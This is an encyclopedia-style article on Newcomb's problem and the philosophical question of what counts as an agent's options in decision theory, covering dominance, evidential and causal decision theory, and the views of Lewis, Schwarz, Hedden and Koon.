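# Options and counterfactuals in Newcomb's problem

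## Newcomb's problem and the parts of a decision problem

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. An agent must choose between taking one box and taking two, and a very reliable predictor has already set the boxes' contents based on a forecast of that choice. The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It became famous because two ordinary rules of choice that usually agree give different answers in this case. One rule is to choose the act with the best average result, and the other is to choose the act that does better whatever the facts turn out to be.

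More than half a century later, there is no agreed answer. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, suspects that this is partly because writers on the subject leave key concepts in their models vague or undefined. The dispute rests in particular on which acts are open to the agent and what would be true if the agent performed each of them.

### The problem

Nozick restated the puzzle for a general audience in a piece printed in Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. There are two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. Before the choice, a being with a long record of correct forecasts has predicted what the agent will do. The predictor put the million in the second box if he predicted that the agent would take only that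 box. He left it empty if he predicted that the agent would take both or let some random event decide. The agent knows all this, and the predictor knows that the agent knows it.

Later writers changed the details a little. In the 1969 version the agent could see into neither box and had only "enormous confidence" in the predictor, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*; it is now usual to make the $1,000 box transparent and to put a figure on the predictor's accuracy. The payoffs are the same either way:

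| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes ("two-boxing") | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Tables of this kind have been standard since the statistician Leonard Savage's work of 1954, as Thoma notes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their parts with a simpler case that has no predictor. Someone finds a mushroom that is either a delicious paddy straw or a poisonous death cap, and wonders whether to eat it. The rows are the *acts*, eating it and leaving it. The columns are the *states*, which are ways the world might be that the agent is unsure of and that determine which act leads to which result. Here the states are the two kinds of mushroom. The cells hold the *outcomes*. Eating leaves the agent satisfied if the mushroom is a paddy straw and dead if it is a death cap, and not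 eating leaves the agent hungry either way. An outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, so a table that left out the agent's dislike of mushrooms, for example, would be wrong.

A decision problem also includes utilities and credences. The *utility* of an outcome measures how much the agent wants it; the textbook assigns +1 to the good meal, −1 to hunger and −100 to death. *Credence* is the agent's degree of confidence that something is true, from 0 to 1. If exactly one of a set of states must hold, the credences in those states must add up to 1 (0.8 for the paddy straw, 0.2 for the death cap). The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is if it performs the act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is usually assumed to want only money, and utility is assumed to increase linearly with dollars.

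Sometimes the averaging is unnecessary. One act *dominates* another if it leads to a better outcome in every state. Neither act dominates in the mushroom case, since eating is better in one column and worse in the other. In the table of boxes, two-boxing dominates because it is $1,000 better in both columns.

### One box or two

The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. If the agent takes both boxes, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, in which case the agent gets $1,000. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the predictor almost certainly foresaw that and put $1 million in it. Most people who took only the opaque box in the past got the million, and most who took both did not. An agent who wants only money should therefore take only the opaque box.

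The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change whether the million is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't, so the agent should take both. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has promised to signal which choice would leave the agent better off. Whatever the friend has seen, the signal will be to take both. The agent can therefore work out the advice without looking at the signal, and could do so even if there were no friend.

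A consistent two-boxer expects to find the opaque box empty and to leave with $1,000, and still thinks that taking both boxes was the better choice. Many of Gardner's readers took the second argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor, a reading Nozick thought too simple. One-boxers do end up rich, but the two-boxer replies (again in the textbook) that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, and not because they bought the ticket.

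People still disagree about whether to take one box or two. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Another 13 correspondents thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, four thought such a predictor could not exist, and five recommended some form of cheating. Professional philosophers slightly favour two boxes. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

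### Four possible worlds

A second table helps show what the two sides disagree about by listing the *possible worlds*, the complete ways things might turn out as far as the problem is concerned. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, as in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), and the agent begins undecided, with credence 0.5 in each act. Then 99% of the agent's credence in one-boxing goes to worlds where the opaque box is full, and 99% of the credence in two-boxing goes to worlds where it is empty.

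| World | Act | Opaque box | Payoff | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | One box | Full | $1,000,000 | 0.495 |
| W2 | One box | Empty | $0 | 0.005 |
| W3 | Two boxes | Full | $1,001,000 | 0.005 |
| W4 | Two boxes | Empty | $1,000 | 0.495 |

Starting with equal credence in one-boxing and two-boxing is convenient, and it also removes an ambiguity. "99% accurate" might mean that 99% of one-boxers find the box full, or that 99% of the people who find it full are one-boxers. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with a proof that the second does not entail the first. In the table both proportions are 0.495 out of 0.5, so both readings hold. The proportions can differ when the starting credences are unequal. Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 in one-boxing, and the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Then W2 gets 0.009 and W4 gets 0.099, so only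 about 92% of the credence in an empty box belongs to two-boxing.

The payoff table sorts these four worlds into columns by what is in the box: W1 and W3 on the left, W2 and W4 on the right. Nothing forces that choice. One could just as well sort them by whether the predictor was right:

| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 (W1) | $0 (W2) |
| Two boxes | $1,000 (W4) | $1,001,000 (W3) |

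The worlds and payoffs are the same as before, but two-boxing no longer dominates, because one-boxing is far better in the left column and far worse in the right. So the dominance argument for two-boxing depends on how we divide the worlds into states, and its defenders need to give a reason for preferring their division.

Dominance reasoning requires states that are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He is right about the outcome of each act in each state, but he is wrong to use passing and failing as the states, because studying makes passing more likely.

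Independence has more than one sense, and many of Gardner's correspondents meant probabilistic independence. The agent's credence that the box is full is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so "full" and "empty" depend on the act in this sense, as "pass" and "fail" do. "Right" and "wrong" are independent of the act, since the predictor is right with probability 0.99 whichever act the agent performs. On this view the second table is the proper one, and dominance has no bearing on the problem.

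Nozick had set out this position in 1969 but rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for the disease also produces a bent for scholarship. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer graduate school whether or not he has the gene. But choosing it would be evidence that S was his father, so he picks baseball to make an early death less likely. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is probabilistically dependent on who his father was, but it has no effect on who his father was. Nozick concluded that what matters is whether an act *influences* the state, not just whether it is evidence about the state. By that standard, the full box and the empty box are acceptable states, and two-boxing dominates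 after all.

The example shows that probabilistic dependence is not always a reason to give up dominance, but it does not show that the opaque box is like the gene. Nozick wrote that anyone who argues from a clear case to an unclear one must also explain why the unclear case is less clear, and that the explanation must not itself give a reason to decide the two cases differently. He applied the same requirement to one-boxers, such as the reader who held that the problem was equivalent to one where the human moves first and in the open. One possibly relevant difference between the predictor and the gene is that only the predictor reasons about what the agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares build their theory on this difference.

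### What the payoff table takes for granted

Anyone who draws the payoff table has already answered two questions, one of which is what goes in the rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as beginning from "a given set of options", where an *option* is one of the alternatives whose expected utility the agent is supposed to compare. Some of Gardner's readers proposed options beyond the seemingly obvious ones in Newcomb's problem. One would take only the $1,000 box. Another would take both boxes and leave the second unopened. A third would turn to a bystander before choosing and offer to sell, for $10,000, the contents of whatever he was about to take. These are easy to rule out by stipulation, and Nozick's clause about random events already deals with another addition, tossing a coin.

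Other letters are harder to dismiss. Some readers said that if the predictor were still watching while they deliberated, they would do their best to decide on one box, and a few of these hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. (Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit.) These readers were treating the decision to one-box and the act of one-boxing as separate things to choose. The payoff table does not settle whether its rows should be decisions, bodily acts, or something else. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that this question cannot be avoided once decision theory serves as a model of how agents do or should choose. Someone who knew all of a rational agent's credences and utilities still could not work out what the agent would do without knowing the options. A bare list of acts is not enough, because the same act can be described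 in many ways. Like many decision theorists, McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, treats options as *propositions*, which can be true or false and to which an agent can give a credence. Roughly, an agent's options are the most specific propositions that it believes it can make true by deciding.

The other question is what the agent would find in the box under each act. Take an agent in W1, who has one-boxed and found the million. If this agent had taken both boxes instead, would it have been in W3, with $1,001,000, or in W4, with $1,000? The dominance argument compares the cells of a column, which treats them as what the agent would get from each act. The answer is then W3 in the first table, where the contents of the box are held fixed, and W4 in the second, where the predictor's success is held fixed. The list of worlds and credences doesn't settle the question,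 since it gives only how likely each combination is, not which world the agent would have been in had it acted differently.

The same gap appears in the definition of expected utility. Written out for the boxes, the expected utility of an act A is

P(full if A) × U(A and full) + P(empty if A) × U(A and empty),

where P stands for probability and U for utility. The payoffs supply the two utilities. The probabilities depend on how one understands the word "if", and the main theories differ over exactly that. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) treats the act as something the agent has learned, so it discards the worlds where the agent does otherwise and rescales the rest, which makes a full box 99% likely under one-boxing and 1% likely under two-boxing. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence, so the probability of a full box stays at 0.5 under both acts.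 *Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, supposes a different output for the agent's whole decision procedure, including the copy or model of it that the predictor consulted, so that the likely contents of the box again vary with the choice. None of these rules can be applied until there is a list of acts to suppose.

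## What a proposition must satisfy to count as an option

An agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem also takes the opaque box, moves a hand, and perhaps picks up a million dollars. Schwarz treats these as descriptions of a single act and asks which of them the agent should use to calculate its expected utility. "Take one box" and "take both boxes" seem the obvious rows for the payoff table, but the choice of description can reverse the advice, and a general rule for choosing is hard to find.

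### Acts as functions and acts as propositions

Decision theorists represent acts in two main ways. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. In his example, a man offers to finish an omelet after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
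|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

On this definition, breaking the egg into the bowl is the function that yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. If two acts had the same outcome in every state, Savage would count them as one. Whatever the cook is unsure about belongs in the states, so a cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet needs four states instead of two. If an act is too coarse, he can split it, for example by adding what he will do for breakfast if the omelet fails. Savage could not formulate rules for how far to take this, and thought it a matter of judgment and experience.

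Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, notes that this framework is limited because it has credences in states but not in states *given acts*. That is awkward for Newcomb's problem, which arises because one-boxing is evidence of a full box.

In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed instead treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, so that choosing an option means making a proposition true. Jeffrey explains in *Decision* that this puts the agent's choices and the rest of nature into a single space of possibilities. The agent can then have credences about its own acts, and the probability of a full box given one-boxing is well defined.

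An agent can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one, and Jeffrey's theory assigns a value to each, though the agent can choose neither. To apply the theory, one must first pick out the propositions that are, in Jeffrey's phrase, "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Skyrms observes that this takes causal judgment, although Jeffrey designed the system to do without causal notions. Savage's framework raises a similar question, because people choose between concrete acts, such as eating a berry or saying "yes", and one still has to work out which function from states to outcomes represents each act.

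### Lewis's partition

David Lewis defined options in the 1981 paper that set out his version of causal decision theory. On his definition, an agent's options form a *partition*, a set of propositions exactly one of which is true in each possible world. The agent must be able to make any one of these propositions true at will, but unable to make anything more specific true at will. The options therefore describe the act in as much detail as the agent controls.

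Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, argues that Lewis's definition can't be right. Suppose I can raise my hand at will. Caesar crossed the Rubicon and nothing I do will change that, so by raising my hand I also make it true that I raise my hand *and* Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This conjunction is more specific than "I raise my hand", so on Lewis's definition "I raise my hand" is not an option. The same reasoning applies to anything else I might do, so all of my options would have to entail that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. They would not form a partition, because they would leave out every world in which he didn't.

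Schwarz gives a less exotic example in *What are our options? (again)*. Bob correctly suspects, but isn't certain, that the button in front of him is a light switch.

| | Light switch | Not a light switch |
|---|---|---|
| Bob presses | A1 | A2 |
| Bob does not press | A3 | A4 |

Bob's options should be pressing (A1 or A2) and not pressing (A3 or A4). But the button really is a light switch, so he can make A1 true by pressing it and A3 true by leaving it alone. These are more specific, so they take priority under Lewis's definition. Some other option would then have to cover A2 and A4, but Bob can't make either true. Schwarz concludes that in many ordinary situations nothing qualifies as an option on Lewis's definition.

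Schwarz argues that I can make the conjunction about Caesar true even though I have no influence on half of it. "I raise my hand" is itself equivalent to a conjunction: I have a hand, and either I have no hand or I raise it. If all I can do is raise or lower my hand, I have no influence on whether I have one. So if lacking influence on half of a conjunction ruled it out, raising my hand would be ruled out too.

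He thinks the definition's real fault is that it ignores what the agent is unsure of. If I am certain that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, all my options can entail it without harm. But suppose I am on a quiz show where raising my hand counts as betting that he did. If the option of raising my hand entails that he crossed, the bet can't lose, however unsure I am that he did.

Schwarz's first repair was that no option may entail a fact that the agent is uncertain of and cannot control. He later thought this too weak, because it seemed to allow "Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch" as an option. Read literally, though, the repair seems too strong. "I raise my hand" entails "I raise my hand or Caesar crossed the Rubicon", which is true whatever I do and which I may well doubt. The rule would therefore exclude raising my hand as an option.

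### The berry

Schwarz has an example in which the description of an act plainly matters to the advice. Someone out for a walk finds a shrub with berries on it. They are in fact blueberries, but for all she knows they are poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose that her credence is 0.7 that they are blueberries and 0.3 that they are poisonous, that eating a blueberry is worth 10 and eating a tutsan berry −100, and that leaving the shrub alone is worth 0. Then:

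- "Eat a berry from the shrub" has expected utility 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23.
- "Eat a blueberry" has expected utility 1 × 10 + 0 × (−100) = 10.

She should walk on if the list of options contains "eat a berry", but eat if it contains "eat a blueberry", even though both phrases describe the same act, since the berries are blueberries. The calculation for "eat a blueberry" ignores the danger because it supposes that she eats a blueberry, in which case there is no chance of poisoning. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, "eat a blueberry" would still score 10 even if she were 99% sure that the berries were poisonous. But she should eat only if her credence that they are blueberries is above about 0.91.

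A description can also contain too little. Suppose she has a cracker in her bag, worth 5, and thinks it 80% likely that if she eats anything it will be the cracker. Conditioning on "eat something" gives an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−23) = −0.6, which is worse than eating nothing. If those were the only two options listed, the calculation would favor eating nothing, although eating the cracker is the best thing she can do.

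### What the agent can do

Schwarz first explains what it means for an agent to be able to do something, in order to say how much a description should contain. A hiker at a junction has the kind of control that matters to decision theory, because whether she turns left or right depends on her beliefs and desires. A person who falls out of a helicopter lacks that control, because she will hit the ground whatever she wants or believes.

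But an agent can't do everything that some change in her psychology would bring about. Some change in my beliefs would make me believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but I can't believe it at will. Schwarz therefore adds a step between attitudes and behaviour. Beliefs and desires cause a *decision*, an inner state that causes the act. A decision is *available* if the agent could have beliefs and desires that would cause her to make it. The agent can do something, in the relevant sense, if some available decision would bring it about.

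He then proposes three conditions that connect the agent's options with what it can do. He claims that they are intuitive and fit together well, but doesn't claim to prove them.

Under the *ability* condition, a proposition is an option only if some available decision would make it true. Without this condition, "lift off into the sky" could be one of the hiker's options at the junction. If flying had the highest expected utility, she would then count as irrational for staying on the ground.

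*Cover* requires that, for anything the agent can make true, there is an option such that, if the agent chose it, that thing would be true. In effect, every available decision must correspond to choosing some option. If the hiker can turn either left or right, a table with a row only for turning left is inadequate.

Options must satisfy *maximality*, which means that no option entails another. If raising the left hand and raising the right hand are both options, raising a hand should not be a third.

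These conditions are not enough to solve the berry problem. "Eat a blueberry" satisfies Ability, because the walker can eat one, and Cover and Maximality don't rule it out. Some vague descriptions also satisfy the conditions. Schwarz imagines an agent who will receive a reward for closing her eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them intentionally. She can't close them unintentionally by deciding to, so she sensibly keeps them open. But if she did close them, it would most likely be by accident, so "close my eyes" has a high expected utility. If it were an option, she would be irrational not to choose it.

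### What the agent must be certain of

"Eat a blueberry" seems to be a bad option because the walker doesn't know that she can do it. Schwarz considers two ways of turning this thought into a condition:

*Modal Certainty*: a proposition is an option only if the agent has credence 1 that she can make it true.

*Deliberational Certainty* is the principle that a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally come to have credence 1 in it merely by making a decision.

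Modal Certainty and Deliberational Certainty both exclude "eat a blueberry" in the original case. They differ if there are two berries and the walker knows that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. She can be certain that some decision open to her would result in her eating the blueberry, since she could reach for either berry. So "eat the blueberry" meets Modal Certainty and has a value of 10. But if she picks a berry, her expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. Deliberational Certainty correctly excludes "eat the blueberry", because making a decision would not make her certain that the berry in her hand is the blueberry.

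The usual argument for Modal Certainty is that decision theory is supposed to advise agents from their own point of view. Schwarz doubts that this requires certainty, because the advice also depends on the agent's beliefs and desires, and a rational agent may be unsure what those are. He finds Deliberational Certainty better supported. In standard models of deliberation, including Skyrms's and those in artificial intelligence textbooks, an agent who chooses an act updates her credences by conditioning on it, so if she can't become certain of a proposition in this way, it isn't what she is choosing.

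Requiring credence 1 is demanding, however, because an agent who has it should be willing to bet her life on the proposition. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) uses an everyday choice to show how ignoring the possibility of failure can lead an agent astray. He wants to go to a film, can get there only by bus, and thinks it 50% likely that the buses are on strike. Suppose the film is worth 10, an evening at home with a book 6, and a fruitless wait at the bus stop 0. "Go to the film" scores 10, because the buses are running in every world where he goes. But setting out for the film is worth only 5, so he should stay at home. Pollock argues that switching to simpler acts doesn't remove the difficulty, since an agent is not guaranteed to be able to perform any ordinary act, even moving a finger, which could be paralysed.

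Schwarz makes the same point with an example in which failure is very unlikely. I am almost sure that I can raise my arms, but I give a credence of 0.001 to the possibility that my muscles have just stopped working. If that possibility has a value of −10,000 and nothing else is at stake, "Raise my arms" scores 0, because it entails that I am not paralysed, while "Leave my arms down" scores −10 or worse. I would then have a reason to raise my arms just because I don't want to be paralysed, which is absurd.

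### The marksman

Using a more cautious description won't work in general, as an example from Jeffrey shows. An experienced marksman aims at a distant target. He adjusts his posture and the direction of the rifle for the wind, the quality of the gun and so on, with such fine control that he is in effect choosing among thousands of configurations of the joints in his body. Which propositions are his options?

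"Hit the target" doesn't count as an option for a shooter, because he can't be certain of hitting it. He can be more confident of doing what "Shoot at the target" describes, but that proposition applies equally to thousands of different things he could do, so a list that contained it and nothing more specific would violate Cover. "Set my joints in configuration V", with the precise forces filled in, does distinguish his acts, but he has no idea which configuration he is adopting and couldn't find out by deciding. Schwarz imagines offering him a prize for adopting exactly configuration V. If that were one of his options, he would be irrational not to win the prize, but failing to win it clearly wouldn't make him irrational.

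Schwarz argues that the marksman controls much more than whether to aim at the target, though not every detail of his movements is voluntary. When the wind picks up, the marksman points the rifle in a slightly different direction because of what he wants and what he knows about the wind. That makes the adjustment a voluntary choice, even if he never puts it into words. Schwarz is therefore not persuaded by the possible reply that the marksman chooses only to aim and that some unconscious process controls his joints.

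Schwarz distinguishes three problems. The *cover problem* arises because options must be specific enough to distinguish all the agent's possible acts, but not so specific that they settle facts the agent is unsure of. An agent with fine control and limited knowledge may have no propositions that meet both requirements.

The *evidence problem* arises even when there are only two acts to tell apart. Both certainty conditions require complete confidence in a proposition that could have been false, such as that the agent's arm will go up, and their evidence never seems to justify that confidence.

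The *ability problem* is a conflict between Ability and the idea that advice should depend on the agent's own perspective. What an agent can do depends on things she may be wrong about, such as her muscles and the state of the path. If her options are whatever she believes she can do, an agent who believes she can fly may be advised to fly. If they are what she can in fact do, the advice depends on facts she has no access to.

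Jeffrey's bolder response was to give up the idea that an option is a single proposition. He thought a choice was more like a gamble. In deciding to eat a berry, the walker adopts one probability for eating a blueberry, another for eating a tutsan berry, and a small one for being struck by lightning first. Jeffrey treats talk of choosing an act as shorthand for choosing a gamble in which that act has a probability near 1. This avoids the demand for certainty, but Schwarz objects that it doesn't explain where the probabilities come from, since they must somehow depend on both what the agent can do and what she believes. Schwarz's own solution keeps options as objects of credence but makes them special "propositions" that describe nothing in the world.

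### "Take one box" and "take both boxes"

The usual rows of Newcomb's problem, "take one box" and "take both boxes", easily satisfy Ability. Even a convinced two-boxer would decide to take one box if she had different beliefs about rational choice, and that decision would lead her to take only the opaque box. The rows also satisfy Maximality, provided that "take one box" means taking *only* the opaque box, since she would take the opaque box whichever choice she made.

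Options should not specify what is in the opaque box. If the box is full, the agent can in fact take both boxes and get $1,001,000, so "take both boxes and find the million" passes Ability. If it were on the list, it would rank above every other option, even though an agent who expects to take both boxes is 99% sure that the million isn't there. Counting it as an option would repeat the blueberry mistake, and the certainty conditions exclude it for the same reason.

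Ability and Deliberational Certainty give different results if the agent is certain that the predictor never errs. If she decided to take one box, she would become certain that it was full, so "take one box and find the million" meets Deliberational Certainty. "Take both boxes and find the opaque one empty" meets it for the same reason. But the opaque box is already either full or empty, and if her decision can't affect which, she can make only one of these propositions true. The other fails Ability. The difference matters because, if these propositions were her options, supposing either of them would settle what was in the box, and causal decision theory would recommend one-boxing, for $1,000,000 rather than $1,000.

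Cover is harder to satisfy. There are countless ways to take a box, with the left hand or the right, at once or after a pause, and a table with two rows lumps them together. Schwarz thinks such simplifications are usually harmless, because the details rarely affect the result. In Newcomb's problem, whether they are harmless depends on the predictor. It doesn't matter which hand the agent uses if the forecast and the payoffs don't depend on it. But in Nozick's version, the predictor leaves the box empty if he expects the agent to let a random event decide. One-boxing on the toss of a coin is then a very different prospect from one-boxing after reflection, and the row "take one box" includes both. The table is adequate only if the agent can't toss a coin or is sure that she won't.

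Strictly speaking, neither row meets the certainty conditions, since the agent's arm might fail her or someone might have glued the box to the table. Jeffrey raises a more specific doubt about whether an agent in Newcomb's problem can become certain of her choice. Write A for one-boxing and B for a full box. The odds that the agent gives to one-boxing must satisfy

P(A) / P(not A) = [P(A given B) × P(B given not A)] / [P(not A given B) × P(B given A)].

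With a predictor who is 99% accurate in both senses, the right-hand side is (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99), which equals 1. An agent who held all these numbers fixed would have to keep a credence of 0.5 in one-boxing and could never decide. Jeffrey concluded that Newcomb problems seem ill posed as decision problems because they specify too much.

The complaint is fair when a statement of the problem fixes all four conditional probabilities, but it is easy to fix fewer. Jeffrey says that in an ordinary decision, the probabilities of the states given the acts stay constant while the agent deliberates, and the probabilities of the acts given the states change. So one can stipulate that 99% of one-boxers find the box full and 99% of two-boxers find it empty, and leave open what proportion of full boxes go to one-boxers. The agent's credence in one-boxing can then rise towards 1 as she decides.

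There is still a small chance that she decides on one box but takes both, through a slip or, like some of Gardner's readers, a last-minute change of mind. One can ignore this in most choices, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor may have forecast either her decision or the movement of her hand. When the two differ, the contents of the box depend on which he forecast.

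## Whether options depend on the agent's mind or on the world

An agent who decides to take one box may still end up taking both, so the rows of the payoff table might list decisions instead of physical actions. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that we should do this for every choice, not just Newcomb's. On his view, an agent's options are the decisions she can make, and they depend only on what she believes and wants. His critics reply that even making a decision depends partly on the world.

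### Hedden's argument for decisions

Hedden is interested in what an agent ought to do given how things look to her. If your friend has a headache and you have pills you reasonably believe are painkillers, there is a sense in which you ought to hand them over, even if they are really rat poison. This "ought" is supposed to guide the agent, so she must normally be in a position to know what she ought to do. We also use it to judge when she deserves criticism and to predict what she will do if she is rational.

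Expected utility can do all this only with a suitable list of options, and Hedden thinks the list must meet three requirements:

- *Ability*: if something is an option for an agent, she can do it.
- *Belief*: if something is an option for an agent, she believes that she can do it.
- *Supervenience*: if something is an option for an agent, it is an option for anyone with the same beliefs and desires.

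Ability appeared earlier among Schwarz's conditions. The argument for Belief uses the example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She can in fact ford it, but the water is up to mid-thigh and she seriously doubts that she can. Suppose that carrying on with the hike is worth 10, going home is worth 5, ending up in the rapids is worth −50, and she is 70% confident that she would get across if she tried. "Ford the creek" scores 10, because it entails that she gets across. But trying is worth only 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, and nobody would call her irrational for turning back. Counting "ford the creek" as one of her options is the same mistake as in Pollock's example of the film and the bus strike.

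To argue for Supervenience, Hedden introduces Twin Jane, who has exactly Jane's beliefs and desires but faces a creek that she cannot ford. If an agent's options were the actions she is able to perform, it might be that Jane ought to cross and her twin ought to go home. Neither could work out which of these she ought to do. If both went home, we would have to criticise Jane and excuse her twin for the same choice, made for the same reasons. We would also have to predict that two rational people in the same state of mind would act differently.

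If an agent's options are overt acts, such as fording a creek, they can't meet all three requirements. Listing what she can do violates Belief and Supervenience. Listing what she believes she can do violates Ability, since she may be wrong. Listing only what she knows she can do also violates Supervenience, because two equally confident hikers will have different options whenever only one of them is mistaken.

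Hedden therefore takes an agent's options at a given time to be propositions of the form "she decides now to do such-and-such". The agent can make each one true, no two are compatible, and together they include every decision she could make. Jane can decide to ford the creek without being sure of reaching the other side, and the expected utility of that decision is −8, as it should be.

This meets the requirements only if an agent's beliefs and desires settle which decisions she can make. Hedden's example is Michael Bratman's theory that you can decide to do something unless you believe you would fail to carry the decision out. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*, from 1983, supports the theory. In an hour, someone will offer you a drink that would make you ill for a while. You will get a large sum of money if you decide now to drink it, whether or not you later do. You know that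 you will reconsider and refuse when the time comes, so it seems you can't make the decision, however much you want the money.

The puzzle applies to the readers of Gardner's column who planned to decide on one box while the predictor was watching and then take both. If Bratman is right, a reader who expects to switch can't decide on one box, so whether that decision is an option depends on what the reader expects to do.

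### Professor Procrastinate

Hedden's account also gives a tidy answer to a case he adapts from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to write an article. Suppose that accepting and writing it is worth 10, declining is worth 0, and accepting but not writing it is worth −10. Suppose also that the professor is 80% sure of never getting round to writing it after accepting.

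| How we list the options | Expected utilities | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Accept; decline | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6; 0 | Decline |
| Accept and write; accept and don't write; decline | 10; −10; 0 | Accept and write |

Both lists look reasonable, and the professor can take any option on either one. But together they imply that the professor ought to decline and also ought to accept and write, and it is impossible to do both.

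If options are decisions, there is only one list of options. On Bratman's theory, "decide to accept and write" isn't on it, since the professor doesn't expect to follow through. Even if it were, it would rank low for the same reason, so the professor ought to decide to decline. Hedden denies that this excuses the professor too easily. Weakness of will may well be a failure of rationality, but then the failure is a lack of control over one's later self, and deciding to decline is a sensible response to that.

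### Demons, angels and buses

Some obstacles to deciding lie outside the agent's mind. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined someone who secretly monitors an agent and will step in only if the agent is about to make a choice the monitor doesn't want. Hedden considers a demon who would strike you down if you were about to make a certain decision. You can't make that decision, although a person with the same beliefs and desires but no demon could. He argues that the demon deprives you of a capacity you need to be subject to the demands of rationality at all, so there is nothing you ought to do.

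Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, imagines a man considering whether to invest his savings or spend them on lottery tickets. Jumping into a woodchipper is a third possibility, but a guardian angel would redirect his thoughts if he were about to choose it. He has no wish to die, so the angel does nothing, and he buys the tickets. If the angel's presence exempted him from the demands of rationality, nobody could criticise him for wasting his money. Koon concludes that the angel removes only the woodchipper from his options. On this view, his options depend partly on the angel, who is outside his mind.

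In a later book, Hedden exempted only agents whose best apparent option is blocked. Koon replaces the angel with an imp who would prevent the man from investing. Choosing the woodchipper over the tickets would still be a grave failure of rationality.

His main argument doesn't need anyone to be watching the agent:

1. Any agent at any moment could have a mental duplicate who ceases to exist immediately afterwards, perhaps because of an unseen bus.
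2. The duplicate can't exercise any of her apparent options, because even making a decision takes time.
3. By Ability, she therefore has no options.
4. So every agent could have a mental duplicate with no options.
5. By Supervenience, an agent has no options if she could have a duplicate without any.
6. So nobody ever has any options.

If Supervenience and Ability are both true, the mere possibility of the bus is enough to imply that people have no options. Since people plainly do have options, Koon rejects Supervenience. He keeps Ability because without it, people would be at fault for failing to do things they were unable to do, such as curing cancer.

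Koon's third step requires only that an option depend on the right circumstances as well as a general ability. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, explains why the ability alone is not enough. The tennis player Andy Murray has the general ability to serve even when he is nowhere near a court, but serving isn't then one of his options. So weakening "can" to mean general ability doesn't save Supervenience. The doomed duplicate has the same general powers of decision as anyone else, but her circumstances prevent her from using them.

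Koon thinks that the Twin Jane case never supported Supervenience. If Twin Jane believes that she can cross, she is wrong about her own options, and that alone makes it hard to guide, judge or predict her, even if Jane didn't exist. The case reveals a wish for options to be *transparent*, meaning that an agent always knows what they are and is never wrong about them. But abilities depend on what happens in the next moment, and nobody has infallible beliefs about that. If Koon is right, no theory of options can fully satisfy Hedden's demands, including one on which options are decisions.

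### Combinations of movements

Without Supervenience, there is less reason to exclude bodily acts from an agent's options. Koon proposes that an option is a combination of simultaneous "atomic movements", one for each of the smallest units that the agent consciously controls. A unit is usually a single muscle or a mental faculty, and an atomic movement specifies exactly what she does with it over a short interval. She must be able to make the whole combination, since she may be able to make either of two movements but not both together.

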